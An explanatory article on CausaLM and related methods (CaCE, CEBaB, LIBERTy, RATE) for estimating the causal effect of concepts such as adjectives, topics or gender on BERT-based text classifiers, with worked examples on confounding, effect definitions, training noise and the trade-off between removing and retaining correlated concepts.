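# Estimating how much a concept affects a text classifier, using representations trained to forget the concept

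## The question, and why correlations do not answer it

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of classes, such as positive or negative. Current classifiers learn the task from labelled examples, and nobody can read the rule they learn from their millions of numerical parameters. People who rely on a classifier often want to know whether some property of the text affects its output. For example, they may want to know whether a program that sorts job applications responds to the applicant's gender, or whether one that reads clinical notes responds to the doctor's prose style. In *CausaLM*, Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to estimate the size of such an effect. They submitted the work to a journal in June 2020 and tested the method on classifiers built on BERT, a language model that Google researchers released in 2018, so their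 results are for models of that generation.

The running example is a sentiment classifier for news articles. A commentary on a State of the Union address names Donald Trump, Ronald Reagan and Nancy Pelosi. It describes Trump's performance as masterful and Trump as petty and vindictive. If the classifier marks the article as negative, the harsh adjectives might be the reason, as they should be for a sentiment classifier. But the reason might also be Trump's name, or the subjects that come up whenever he does, and in that case the classifier has a political bias. Commentators choose their adjectives according to whom they are writing about, so particular politicians and adjectives tend to appear together in such articles, and a count of which articles are classified as negative will link both to the negative label.

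### Encoders, heads and concepts

Classifiers of this kind have two parts. An encoder turns the text into vectors (lists of numbers), which together form the text's representation. A much smaller classification head turns the representation into a probability for each class. If X is the text, φ the encoder and f the head, the output is f(φ(X)).

The encoder gets most of its training before it is given a specific task. BERT's designers took a very large body of unlabelled text, hid some of the words, and trained the network to predict them from the surrounding words. They also trained it to judge whether one sentence followed another. To predict hidden words well, a network has to learn a good deal about grammar, subject and tone, which is why its vectors are useful for other tasks. Developers can then continue the training on further texts or tasks, an optional stage known as fine-tuning.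 Finally, they attach a head and train the whole network on labelled examples of the task they care about. CausaLM makes its change in the optional middle stage, before the classifier is trained on any sentiment labels.

In this literature, a concept is a human-readable property of a text, such as its topic, its level of formality, or the gender of the person it describes. It is a larger unit than a word. Feder and colleagues point out that if someone deleted a politician's name from an article, a second classifier could probably still identify the politician from the rest of the text. Deleting the words that express a concept most directly therefore leaves the concept in the text and measures only the influence of those words.

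### Observing a concept and setting it

Confounding makes the tally of political articles misleading. A confounder is a variable that influences both the concept under study and the rest of the text, and so distorts a simple comparison. If we want to know how much adjectives matter, the politician is a confounder, because the politician affects both the writer's choice of adjectives and many other parts of the article. Feder and colleagues give a medical example with higher stakes, in which a doctor who writes wordy notes also sees more severely depressed patients than usual. A network trained on those notes could learn to treat wordiness as a sign of depression. It would score well on further notes from the same doctor but put a terser colleague's patients at risk.

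Estimates of a concept's effect on a classifier can be confounded even though an engineer can inspect and rerun every step from the text to the output. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), who studied images in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, trace the difficulty to the process by which concepts give rise to the input. That process is not known exactly, since it involves streets, weather and cameras for a photograph, and a writer's thoughts for an article.

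A structural causal model is the standard way to write down both paths. It consists of variables and, for each one, an equation that computes it from its direct causes and from a noise term standing for whatever the model leaves out. For texts, the model in CausaLM comes down to two lines:

(C₀, C₁, …, Cₖ) = h(u)

X = g(C₀, C₁, …, Cₖ, v)

Each C represents a concept and equals 1 if the text contains it and 0 if not, and u and v are noise. The function h determines which concepts appear and which tend to appear together. The function g represents how the text is written.

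Observing that C₀ = 1 means selecting the texts in which C₀ is 1. Whatever caused C₀ to be 1 may also have affected the other concepts, so these texts can differ from the rest in many ways. Setting C₀ to 1, written do(C₀ = 1) in Judea Pearl's notation, means overriding h for that one concept, leaving the other concepts as they were, and then producing the text. The average output among texts where C₀ = 1 equals the average output under do(C₀ = 1) when nothing confounds C₀. Otherwise the two averages usually differ, and the causal question is about the average under do(C₀ = 1).

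A counterfactual applies the same operation to a single text. It is the article as it would have been with different adjectives and everything else the same. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) defines it precisely as the result of giving the concept a new value while all the noise terms keep theirs. For a real article, nobody knows g or can recover u and v, so any counterfactual text is an approximation. The two-line model also assumes that one concept can change while the others stay the same, which is sometimes hard to imagine. For example, a doctor's recommended treatment follows from the diagnosis, so a note with a different diagnosis and the same recommendation may describe an impossible case.

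### How a comparison goes wrong

An invented collection contains 200 articles, half about politician A, whom the press likes, and half about politician B, whom it dislikes. The classifier's output depends only on which politician an article is about, not on its adjectives.

| Politician | Adjectives | Number of articles | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | warm | 90 | 0.8 |
| A | cold | 10 | 0.8 |
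| B | warm | 10 | 0.2 |
| B | cold | 90 | 0.2 |

An analyst who wants to measure the effect of warm adjectives compares articles that have them with articles that do not. The mean for the first group is (90 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.2) / 100 = 0.74. For the second it is (10 × 0.8 + 90 × 0.2) / 100 = 0.26. The difference is 0.48, and the analyst concludes that the classifier responds strongly to tone, as it should.

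Suppose we instead rewrite all 200 articles with warm adjectives and change nothing else. Half are still about A and half about B, so the mean score is 0.5. It is also 0.5 if we rewrite them all with cold adjectives, so the effect of the adjectives is zero. The 0.48 difference came entirely from the politicians. The share of articles about A differs by 0.8 between the two original groups, and the classifier scores articles about A 0.6 higher than articles about B, which gives 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

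Confounding can also hide a real effect. On the same 200 articles, a different classifier might give articles about A a score of 0.45 when warm and 0.05 when cold, and articles about B 0.95 and 0.55. Warm adjectives now add 0.4 to any article's score. Yet the warm and cold groups both average 0.5, because most of the warm articles are about A, and the classifier scores articles about A lower than articles about B. In the CausaLM experiments, the plain comparison came out well below the true effect in seven of nine tests and above it in the other two.

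Trained networks behave like the classifier in the table often enough for this to matter in practice. Goyal and colleagues generated pictures of a single bar and trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In one version of the data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. Given enough training pictures, the network learned to ignore colour. Its prediction stayed the same when the experimenters switched only the bar's colour. Yet TCAV, an earlier method for scoring the importance of concepts, gave colour the maximum score of 1.0. It had given colour a score of zero on data with the colours evenly balanced. Goyal and colleagues class TCAV as a correlational method.

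*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar test for text, using a sentiment classifier that the length of a film review should barely affect. The test used eleven sets of about 9,000 reviews each. In the first set, half of the positive reviews were long, and the share rose step by step until, in the last set, all the positive reviews were long and all the negative ones were short. The classifier was the same throughout, so its sensitivity to length should have been roughly constant, but the difference between its average output on long and short reviews changed markedly with the make-up of the set. When Reber and colleagues had a language model rewrite each review to be longer or shorter, and compared outputs on the rewritten versions, the estimates stayed near zero.

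Comparing only articles about the same politician brings the difference in the table down to zero. This works because the table lists the only confounder. In a real collection, the analyst would have to think of every confounder and label every text for it, and Goyal and colleagues saw little hope of doing this for photographs. Some groups can also be empty. For example, the last of the eleven sets of reviews has no short positive reviews to compare with the long ones.

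### Changing the text or changing the representation

The analyst therefore needs the classifier's output on a stand-in for the counterfactual. One way to create a stand-in is to edit the text. A crude edit is easy for adjectives, because the analyst can delete them, turning "It's a lovely table" into "It's a table". Changing the politician in an article is much harder, because the topics and the other people mentioned would have to change to match. Human editors can do this, but they are slow, and too expensive for large collections.

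The alternative to human editors was a generative model, a network that produces new examples on request. Goyal and colleagues had used one for images. They trained it to produce a picture from a list of concepts and a random code, then kept the code fixed, switched one concept, and compared the classifier's outputs on the two pictures. They warned that the generator could also learn the confounding, for instance by drawing a car whenever someone asked for a bicycle.

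Feder and colleagues judged in 2020 that text generators were not good enough for this because they struggled to write realistic text with specified content. Their evidence included the papers on OpenAI's first two GPT models. Explaining the prediction for one particular article requires a version of that article that preserves all the other information, which is harder than generating two new articles, one with the concept and one without. Their judgment about text generators no longer holds. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, obtained strong explanations by prompting a language model to make the edit, and *Walk the Talk?* (2025) relies on the same kind of edit.

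CausaLM leaves the text as it is and changes the encoder. Suppose X and X′ are two versions of an article that differ only in their adjectives. If an altered encoder φ′ yields the same output for both, so that f(φ′(X)) = f(φ′(X′)), then its representation of X can stand in for an article whose adjectives make no difference, and nobody has to write that article. However, an encoder that produced the same vector for every text would also satisfy this equation, and it would be useless. The altered encoder must therefore still represent the other concepts much as the original did, and most of the difficulty in the method comes from meeting both requirements at once.

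### The method and its origins

The analyst chooses a treated concept, whose effect is to be estimated, and one or more control concepts, which are related to it and must be preserved. The analyst then further trains a copy of the pretrained encoder so that the treated concept is hard to predict from the copy's vectors while the control concepts remain easy to predict. This copy produces the counterfactual representation, and the unmodified encoder produces the original representation. The analyst trains a classifier for the task on each representation and runs every test text through both. The estimated effect of the concept is the distance between the two classifiers' predicted probabilities, averaged over the test texts.

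This procedure aims to estimate the causal concept effect, which the 2019 paper on images defined as the difference between a classifier's average output with a concept set to present and its average output with the concept set to absent. Amir Feder and Uri Shalit were among that paper's authors and later wrote CausaLM with Nadav Oved and Roi Reichart. The 2019 paper opens with the example of a data set in which cars and bicycles tend to appear together. A good bicycle detector gives virtually the same answer after someone edits the cars out of the pictures, but many explanation methods would still name cars as a reason for its decisions.

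Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) had used the training technique earlier, for a different purpose, in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*. They wanted a classifier trained on labeled data of one kind, such as film reviews, to work on unlabeled data of another kind, such as book reviews. They trained the encoder to support the main task while making it hard for a second classifier to identify which collection a text came from. An added layer reversed the training signal passing back from the second classifier to the encoder, so that both goals could be pursued in one ordinary training run. Their tests included classifying the sentiment of Amazon product reviews. Feder and colleagues kept this arrangement but had the second classifier predict the treated concept instead of the text's origin.

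## Defining the effect for one text and for many

A classifier produces a probability for every class and for every text, and an analyst who wants a single number for the effect of a concept has to combine them all. The order in which the analyst combines them can change the answer. Feder and colleagues built their measure from a standard quantity in statistics, the average treatment effect (ATE). In a drug trial, T equals 1 for patients who take the drug and 0 for those who do not, and Y is an outcome such as blood pressure. Then

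ATE = E[Y | do(T = 1)] − E[Y | do(T = 0)]

where E stands for an average over the population. The formula compares the mean blood pressure if everyone took the drug with the mean if nobody did. A result of −8 means that the drug lowers blood pressure by 8 points on average. The result would also be −8 if the drug lowered it by 20 points in half of the patients and raised it by 4 in the other half.

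The causal concept effect (CaCE) puts a concept in the place of the drug and the classifier's output in the place of the blood pressure. The output is a list of probabilities, and the changes in such a list always add up to zero, because one class can gain only what the others lose. Feder and colleagues therefore drop the minus signs before adding:

CaCE = ‖E[p(X) | do(C = 1)] − E[p(X) | do(C = 0)]‖

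Here p(X) is the list of class probabilities for text X, and the double bars stand for the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute differences. In the paper's three-class example, the classifier outputs (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for the original text and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) for the counterfactual. The differences are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, so the effect is 0.6.

This scale runs from 0 to 2, reaching 2 when the classifier goes from being certain of one class to being certain of another. Half the effect is the amount of probability that has moved between classes, which is 0.3 in the example. With two classes, an effect of 0.4 means that the probability of "positive" has changed by 0.2. The difference of 0.48 between warm and cold articles in the invented collection counted only the probability of "positive", so it would be 0.96 on this scale.

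### From counterfactual texts to counterfactual representations

CaCE compares two imagined collections, but an analyst usually starts with a real one and wants to know what the concept contributes to the predictions for its texts. For this purpose Feder and colleagues define the example-based average treatment effect (EATE). If X′ is the text X with the concept taken out and everything else kept, then

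EATE = ‖E[p(X)] − E[p(X′)]‖

EATE requires someone to write X′ for every text, so the textual representation-based average treatment effect (TReATE) uses the counterfactual representation instead. Let p_O(X) be the output of the classifier built on the original representation, and p_CF(X) the output of the classifier built on the counterfactual representation. Equation 8 in the paper then comes down to

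TReATE = ‖E[p_O(X)] − E[p_CF(X)]‖

The corresponding quantity for a single text x is TRITE, the textual representation-based individual treatment effect:

TRITE(x) = ‖p_O(x) − p_CF(x)‖

In Equation 10, Feder and colleagues calculate TReATE again, this time as the mean of TRITE over all the texts in the test set. They describe TRITE as the average of the absolute differences across the classes, but their formula adds the differences up. With two classes, averaging would halve every figure, so anyone comparing their own results with the published ones needs to use the sum.

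Both versions of TReATE also depend on how common the concept is. The classifier's prediction for a review without adjectives should hardly change when the representation forgets adjectives. A test set full of such reviews will therefore give a low average TReATE, even if the classifier responds strongly to adjectives wherever they occur.

### The size of the mean change and the mean size of the changes

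Equations 8 and 10 can give very different results, even though they look equivalent. Suppose a test set has two texts, and the classifier built on the original representation outputs (0.6, 0.4) for both. With the counterfactual representation, the output changes to (0.8, 0.2) for one text and (0.4, 0.6) for the other. The mean output is (0.6, 0.4) before and after, so Equation 8 gives 0. Each text's output changes by 0.2 in both classes, so its TRITE is 0.4, and Equation 10 gives 0.4.

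Equation 8 averages the changes in class probabilities across texts and then takes the size of the result, so changes in opposite directions cancel. Equation 10 avoids this by taking the size of each text's change before averaging. Its result is therefore never smaller than that of Equation 8, and the two are equal only if, for each class, no text's probability rises while another's falls.

The published estimates average the size of the changes and ignore their direction. Feder and colleagues refer to the estimator in their experiments as Equation 8 in one paragraph and Equation 10 in the next, but the formula they then write out takes the absolute difference for each text. An estimate of 0.125 for gender, in a classifier that assigns emotions to sentences about people, therefore means that the predictions changed by 0.125 on average. It does not show whether the classifier associates joy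 with women or with men.

Averaging the sizes of the changes, without their signs, is better for some questions, such as how heavily a classifier relies on adjectives. Removing the adjectives from a glowing review should make it look less positive, and removing them from a scathing review should make it look less negative. In a collection with equal numbers of both, the mean signed change could be close to zero even though the classifier relies on adjectives in every review. The signs are needed for other questions, such as whether a hiring program gives women lower scores because they are women.

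The choice also affects the comparison with correlational methods. To test their estimates, Feder and colleagues measured the true effect by running one classifier on pairs of texts, such as a sentence about a woman and the same sentence about a man. They took the size of the difference for each pair and then averaged the sizes (Equation 10). For CONEXP, which compares texts that have the concept with texts that do not, they averaged the outputs in each group first and then took the size of the difference between the averages (Equation 8). CONEXP can therefore fall far below their true effect even when nothing confounds the concept. In the adjectives experiment with no added correlation, CONEXP was 0.01 and the true effect was 0.397. Much of that gap may come from cancellation between positive and negative reviews, so it is weak evidence about confounding.

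An analyst can avoid the choice by keeping the signed change in each class's probability for each text. The mean change for each class, calculated separately for texts about women and texts about men, shows the direction of the effect, and the mean of TRITE shows its size. Both means come from outputs the analyst already has.

### The signed effect for one text

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, kept the sign. They collected restaurant reviews and paid people to rewrite them so that one aspect of the visit (food, service, ambiance or noise) became good or bad, or went unmentioned. For each rewritten review they could then work out the individual causal concept effect (ICaCE):

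ICaCE = E[p(X) | do(C = c′), U = u] − p(x)

The original review is x, and u is the restaurant visit that led to it. The formula changes the concept from its actual value c to a new value c′ and keeps the visit the same. It still takes an average because one visit could lead to many differently worded reviews. In practice there is one edited review x′, and the effect is p(x′) − p(x). The wording makes some difference, though in most of the collection's 176 pairs of edits that share an original review and an editing goal, the two overall ratings differ by at most one star.

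ICaCE is a list with one entry per class. For the three-class example it would be (−0.2, −0.1, +0.3), meaning that the third class's probability rose and the other two fell. Reversing the edit reverses every sign. Abraham and colleagues rewrote TRITE in the same form, as p_CF(x) − p_O(x), spelling it TReITE. Averaging these signed lists and then taking the absolute values gives Equation 8, while taking the absolute values first gives Equation 10. Equation 8 cannot be calculated from the absolute values alone.

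They also define an absolute effect for a whole collection, which differs from Equation 10. They first average the signed effects over all reviews that underwent the same change of value, such as from bad food to good. They then take the absolute value of each average and average these over the possible changes. Effects can therefore cancel between two reviews that both went from bad food to good, but not between one that went from bad to good and one that went from good to bad. This definition suits an analyst who believes a given change should push every prediction in the same direction.

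Abraham and colleagues made the individual effect their main measure because they think people mostly want to know why a model gave a certain output for an actual text. Estimating the effect correctly for each text is a stricter requirement for an explanation method than estimating the average correctly. A method that gave every text the same TRITE could match the average for the collection and still be wrong about each text.

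### Removing a concept and switching its value

Unlike ICaCE, TRITE does not include the new value c′. Its encoder has learned to forget the concept, so TRITE can represent only the concept's removal.

A simplified example in *CEBaB* shows the difference between switching a concept's value and removing the concept. A reviewer praises the lobster and the decor, complains about a rude waiter, and gives four stars. If the lobster had been terrible, the rating would have been two stars. If the review had not mentioned the food, it would have been three. Switching the value therefore lowers the rating by two stars, while removing the concept lowers it by one.

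Abraham and colleagues measured the same changes for a BERT classifier that predicts the number of stars. These are the average changes in its predicted rating, over five training runs:

| Aspect | From bad to good | From bad to unmentioned | From good to unmentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | +1.90 | +1.00 | −0.82 |
| Service | +1.42 | +0.89 | −0.45 |
| Ambiance | +1.27 | +0.79 | −0.50 |
| Noise | +0.75 | +0.44 | −0.23 |

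Removing an aspect moves the rating roughly a third to two thirds as much as switching it between praise and complaint. The size and direction depend on what the review originally said. For service, removing a complaint has about twice the effect of removing praise. In a collection where half the reviews praise the food and half complain about it, removing the food aspect would change the mean rating by only 0.09 stars, although individual ratings would move by at least 0.91 stars on average.

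For a review that praises the food, CausaLM gives the same estimate whether the analyst wants the effect of criticizing the food instead or of not mentioning it. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the method can estimate an effect well only when the concept's new value is "unknown", as when the review no longer mentions the food.

Removing a concept from a text is natural for adjectives but not for gender. Feder and colleagues give the pair "A woman is walking towards her son" and "A man is walking towards his son". A version without the walker's gender might be "A person is walking towards their son", but "person" and "their" add information. A reader might infer that the writer did not know the walker's gender or chose not to reveal it, and a language model has learned associations with these words too. In a longer text, the editor would also have to replace the person's name and every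 detail from which a reader could guess their gender. The resulting text has a third value for gender, and it may be one that nobody would write.

The notation hides this difficulty because C = 0 means that the review has no adjectives in one experiment and that the sentence is about a man in another. In their closing discussion, Feder and colleagues write that deleting gender is not feasible when English sentences express it through words such as "him" and "her", and that the counterfactual of interest is a switch from one gender to the other. Their method does not allow that switch, which they call "a limitation of our framework", but they point out that their estimates for gender and race came close to the effect of switching.

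Removing a concept and switching it need not have effects of the same size. Suppose that a classifier with two classes gives "joy" a probability of 0.7 for the female version of a sentence and 0.5 for the male version. The effect of switching is 0.4 on the scale from 0 to 2. If a representation without gender leads to 0.6 for both versions, removal changes both class probabilities by 0.1 for each version, so the mean TRITE is 0.2, or half the effect of switching. The mean is always half when the test set contains both versions of each sentence and the output without gender lies between the outputs for the two versions. It is greater than half only if the output without gender falls outside that range. If that output were 0.8, the mean TRITE would be 0.4.

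In the gender experiment with no added correlation, the effect of switching gender was 0.086, half of which is 0.043, and the estimate was 0.125. The test set did not contain both versions of every sentence, but it should have been roughly balanced by chance. So it seems unlikely that forgetting gender explains the whole estimate, unless it pushed many predictions outside the range between the predictions for the two versions. Something else probably changed the predictions too, and training a second classifier is an obvious candidate.

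### Two classifiers instead of one

The true effect and ICaCE each come from running two texts through one classifier, while TRITE comes from running one text through two classifiers. Training an encoder further to forget a concept changes its vectors in many ways, and the weights of the old classification head no longer fit them, so each representation needs its own head. Abraham and colleagues made this explicit by giving the second classifier its own symbol in their formula.

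The new head learns from the same labels as the old one, so it can find substitutes for the missing concept. In the invented collection of 200 articles, the original classifier scored articles by politician alone, 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. Suppose 80% of the articles about A and 20% of those about B are labeled positive, and an analyst trains the representation to forget the politician and keep the adjectives. The new head can no longer tell A from B, but it can learn that 74% of the warm articles and 26% of the cold ones are positive, and it will use the adjectives to predict the label.

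For the 180 articles in which A goes with warm adjectives or B with cold ones, the probability of "positive" changes by 0.06, and for the other 20 it changes by 0.54. The TRITE is twice this change, so its mean is (180 × 0.12 + 20 × 1.08) / 200 = 0.216. If the second classifier had found no substitute for the politician and had given every article a probability of 0.5, the mean would have been 0.6. Switching the politician would have moved every prediction by 1.2 on the same scale. The estimate is less than a fifth of that, even though only the politician affects the original classifier, because the second classifier relies on adjectives that the original ignored.

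A low TRITE may mean that the original classifier makes little use of the concept, or that the second classifier has learned to do without it. TRITE measures how much predictions would change if developers rebuilt the classifier on a representation that lacked the concept. This is useful to developers who are considering such a change, but it can mislead someone who wants to explain the decisions of a classifier already in use.

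### The noise floor

Chance also makes the two classifiers differ. Training typically starts the head from random weights and shuffles the examples, so two classifiers trained on the same representation will give slightly different outputs for a given text, even though no concept has been removed. TRITE measures the size of these differences but not their direction, so they don't cancel out across the test set, and the mean of TRITE stays above zero when the true effect is zero.

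A simple model shows how large this floor might be. Suppose there are two classes, and the difference between two runs in the probability of "positive" follows a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.05. Suppose also that removing the concept changes this probability by the same amount for every text. The mean of TRITE would then be as follows.

| Effect of removing the concept | Expected mean of TRITE |
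|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 |
| 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 |

Adding more test texts would make the 0.08 in the top row more precise but would not reduce it. Noise inflates small effects the most and hardly changes large ones, so subtracting 0.08 from every estimate would wrongly turn a correct 0.20 into 0.12. Noise affects the signed mean less because chance differences between texts partly cancel, but a run that happens to favour one class across all texts would still shift it.

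Feder and colleagues measured the true effect with a single classifier, so noise from a second training run raises their estimates but not the measured true effects. This matters most when the true effect is small. In their experiment on race with no added correlation, the true effect was 0.014 and the estimate was 0.046, a difference that a noise floor could explain. The same result suggests that the floor for those sentences was not much above 0.046, but it is weak evidence about the floor for product and film reviews, which are a different task.

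Feder and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals from the spread of the individual effects across test texts, so the intervals show how much the estimate would vary with a different sample of texts, but not with another training run. Their appendix lists a single random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. Abraham and colleagues repeated their experiments with five seeds, but the standard deviations they reported show how stable each method's average score is, not how much two classifiers differ on the same text.

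As a control, Feder and colleagues trained a third encoder, BERT-MLM, in addition to the original and counterfactual encoders. It received further training on the same texts as the counterfactual encoder, but only to predict hidden words, not to forget a concept. They define TReATE(O, MLM) as the mean size of the difference between the outputs of a classifier built on this encoder and one built on the original. This value includes the noise of a second training run and any effect of the extra training on those texts. If the estimate for a concept is no larger than this control value, it is not evidence that the classifier uses the concept.

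Feder and colleagues write in the published paper that they compute TReATE(O, MLM), but their tables of estimated effects omit the values. The front page of their code repository gives the paper's abstract but no results. In a footnote, they mention a related figure, TReATE(MLM, CF), which compares the plainly fine-tuned encoder with the counterfactual one. They left it out because it and two other figures for BERT-MLM were "very similar" to those they discuss.

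That similarity is some reassurance that the choice of starting encoder made little difference to the estimates. It cannot replace the missing control, because two classifiers can be equally far from a third and still be far from each other. If TReATE(O, CF) and TReATE(MLM, CF) were both 0.125, TReATE(O, MLM) could be anything from 0 to 0.25. If it were 0.01, nearly all of the estimate would come from the training to forget, but if it were 0.12, the analyst could get almost the same estimate without removing anything.

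An analyst can fill this gap by training several classifiers on the original representation with different seeds and calculating the mean size of the differences between their predictions. This measures only the noise from training the classifier. The comparison with a plainly fine-tuned encoder also includes the effect of further training on the texts. A third encoder could go through the full procedure with the labels for the treated concept shuffled at random, which would show how much the training to forget changes the predictions when the labels carry no information about the concept.

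## Choosing which other concepts to hold fixed

An encoder trained to forget adjectives may also lose other information, such as which politician an article is about. The estimate for adjectives would then include part of the politician's effect. The control concepts are meant to prevent this. Feder and colleagues choose them using a causal graph, a diagram with a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to each thing it affects.

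### Reading the controls from a graph

The graph for the news articles has points for the politician, the adjectives, the text, its representation and the classifier's output. Arrows run from both concepts to the text, from the text to the representation, and from the representation to the output. The analyst then asks, for each pair of concepts, whether changing one would change the other. Commentators choose adjectives to suit the politician, so an arrow runs from the politician to the adjectives. If two concepts tend to appear together for reasons the analyst cannot name, the analyst draws a dashed line between them to show a possible common cause. The analyst has to use knowledge of how people write such texts to decide on the arrows, because an arrow in either direction can produce the same correlation.

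The right controls depend on which concept is the treatment. If the adjectives are the treatment, the politician is a confounder and should be held fixed. If the politician is the treatment, the adjectives are a mediator, because part of the politician's effect on the output passes through them. Holding the adjectives fixed isolates the rest, the direct effect, which shows whether the classifier treats two politicians differently when writers describe both in the same tone. Letting the adjectives change with the politician gives the total effect, which shows how differently the classifier treats the articles that people actually write about each politician.

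A concept with no link to the treated one cannot confound it, so an analyst could ignore it in most causal studies. It can still matter in CausaLM, because training an encoder to forget one concept may accidentally damage its representation of others.

Whatever the graph, the method still assumes, as the two-line model does, that one concept can change while all the others stay fixed. This is more plausible when the concept is adjectives than when it is a politician.

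### The pairings in the original experiments

The product and film reviews contain no politicians, so for adjectives Feder and colleagues used the other parts of speech as the control. They trained the encoder to label every other word as a noun, a verb and so on, while making it hard to tell whether a hidden word was an adjective. This control helps preserve grammatical information, but product quality is a more likely confounder. Someone whose kettle breaks may call it useless and also mention sending it back. The two tasks also conflict. In "It's a lovely table" with "lovely" hidden, an encoder that recognises "a" as an article and "table" as a noun has good evidence that the missing word is an adjective.

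For topics, they used latent Dirichlet allocation, which describes each text as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of word probabilities. They fitted 50 topics to reviews of books, DVDs, electronics, kitchen appliances and films. For films, the treated topic was the one whose average share in film reviews most exceeded its average share in the other reviews, and the control topic ranked second on this measure. They trained the encoder to forget whether the treated topic's share of a review was above the median, but to retain whether the control topic's share was.

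Topics confound one another by construction, because the 50 shares of a review always add up to one. If the film topic's share falls from 0.4 to 0.1, the other topics must gain 0.3 between them, so nobody can change one topic and hold the other 49 fixed. The constraint also shows up in the correlations. If s₁ is the share of the treated topic, then

Cov(s₁, s₂) + Cov(s₁, s₃) + … + Cov(s₁, s₅₀) = −Var(s₁)

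where Var is the variance and Cov the covariance, which is negative when one share tends to fall as the other rises. The right-hand side is negative, so at least one other topic must tend to shrink when the treated topic grows, whatever the reviews are about. Controlling one topic leaves 48 others to absorb the change. The control was also a topic typical of film reviews, so it is more likely to grow along with the treated topic than to take its place.

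The top ten words for the film topic include "bad", and the first word for the book topic is "boring". Topics like these also partly measure the reviewer's opinion, and holding a second topic fixed does not separate talk about films from complaints about them.

Feder and colleagues used gender and race as controls for each other in a set of artificial sentences about people's emotions. In the balanced version, they chose the person's name at random, so gender and race should be nearly independent and neither could confound the other much. In two other versions, they deliberately correlated gender with the mood label, at 0.074 and 0.245. Emotion then becomes the most important concept to control for. It appears in their causal graph, but race was the only explicit control. The encoder was still trained to predict hidden words, some of which would have been emotion words, and this indirectly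 helped preserve some information about emotion.

### When the treated concept causes another concept

The choice is harder when concepts cause one another. In an appendix, Feder and colleagues imagine a classifier that reads a note about a psychiatric patient and decides whether the hospital should keep or release them. Anxiety, depression and suicidal thoughts influence the doctor's recommendation, which shapes the note. If the encoder forgets depression, it must also lose some information about the recommendation, because the recommendation is evidence of depression. Feder and colleagues conclude that the estimate would mix depression's direct effect with its indirect effect through the recommendation.

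In the graph as described, though, depression affects the note only through the recommendation. A direct effect requires a second arrow, from depression to the note. Real notes would justify that arrow, since nurses and doctors describe symptoms as well as treatment, and the sample note in the appendix reports sadness, guilt and poor concentration.

Estimating the effect of the recommendation is even harder. If the recommendation alone produces the text, a note without one would be blank, so there would be nothing to compare the real note with.

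In CausaLM's second graph, depression is the only cause of the recommendation, and the paper concludes that neither concept's effect can be estimated. Suppose doctors always recommend keeping depressed patients and releasing the others. The two concepts then carry the same information, so an encoder that forgets one forgets both, and no comparison can separate their effects. Switching both together would still be meaningful. But CausaLM removes a concept instead of switching it, and if a patient's condition is unknown, nothing determines what the doctor would have recommended.

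Toker and colleagues measure total effects by writing out an equation for every concept and letting each change pass through to the concepts it influences. One of their data sets consists of artificial interviews with nurses, in which the nurse's department depends on gender, race and a noise term:

department = round(0.5 × gender + 0.4 × race + 0.4 + noise)

Gender is coded as 1 for men and 0 for women, and department as 1 for intensive care and 2 for psychiatry. For a man whose race is coded as 0 and whose noise term is 0.8, the sum is 1.7, which rounds to psychiatry, while for a woman with the same race and noise term it is 1.2, which rounds to intensive care. The department changes this way in one of the published pairs of interviews, so the measured effect of gender includes the effect of changing departments.

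CausaLM has no equivalent step. If the analyst makes the department a control concept, the estimate comes closer to the direct effect of gender. Otherwise, the encoder will lose an unknown amount of information about the department along with the information about gender, and the estimate will include a corresponding part of gender's indirect effect through the department.

Identifying the mediators correctly does not guarantee a better estimate either. On artificial job applications, Toker and colleagues compared four ways of asking a language model to edit one concept. In their preferred version, which matches the definition of a total effect, they named the mediators and told the model to hold only the confounders fixed. By their own figures, this version came third, with an average error of 0.57, although they describe it as the best of the four. Telling the model to hold every other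 concept fixed gave an average error of 0.54.

### Why complete removal and complete retention conflict

Let Z be the representation, T the treated concept and C the control. Suppose that training succeeds completely on both counts, so that Z is independent of T and some function g recovers the control exactly, C = g(Z). Then for any values c and t,

P(C = c, T = t) = P(g(Z) = c, T = t) = P(g(Z) = c) × P(T = t) = P(C = c) × P(T = t)

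The second equality holds because if Z is independent of T, so is anything computed from Z alone. The first and last expressions are therefore equal, which means that C and T are independent. If C and T are correlated, training cannot have fully achieved both goals.

For example, suppose T and C each occur in half of the texts and agree in 90% of them. Anyone who can read C from the vectors can then predict T with 90% accuracy by guessing that the two are the same, no matter how large the encoder is or how long it is trained.

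The same conflict arises when developers try to hide a protected attribute, such as race, from a program that makes decisions about people. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) derives a minimum for the resulting error. If Z is independent of T, a classifier that predicts C from Z must predict "present" at the same rate, q, for texts with T and texts without it. In the example, C is present in 90% of the texts with T and 10% of those without. The classifier's error rate is therefore at least |0.9 − q| in the first group and |0.1 − q| in the second, and these add up to at least 0.8 for any q. The groups are equal in size, so the overall error rate is at least 40%. C, the control that Z was meant to preserve in full, can therefore be predicted with at most 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

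The same calculation for other levels of agreement, with both concepts still present in half of the texts, gives these limits:

| Texts in which T and C agree | Best accuracy on C if T is fully removed | Accuracy on T available to anyone who can read C |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 60% | 90% | 60% |
| 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 60% | 90% |
| 100% | 50% | 100% |

Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, expressed the limits in bits of information, for texts from which both concepts can be read without error. After T is fully removed, the most that can survive about C is

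H(C) − Δ × H(T)

where H is the entropy, which is 1 bit for a concept present in half of the texts, and Δ is the difference in how often C occurs with and without T. In the 90% example this is 1 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 bits. Conversely, a representation that keeps all of C must also keep at least 0.53 bits about T.

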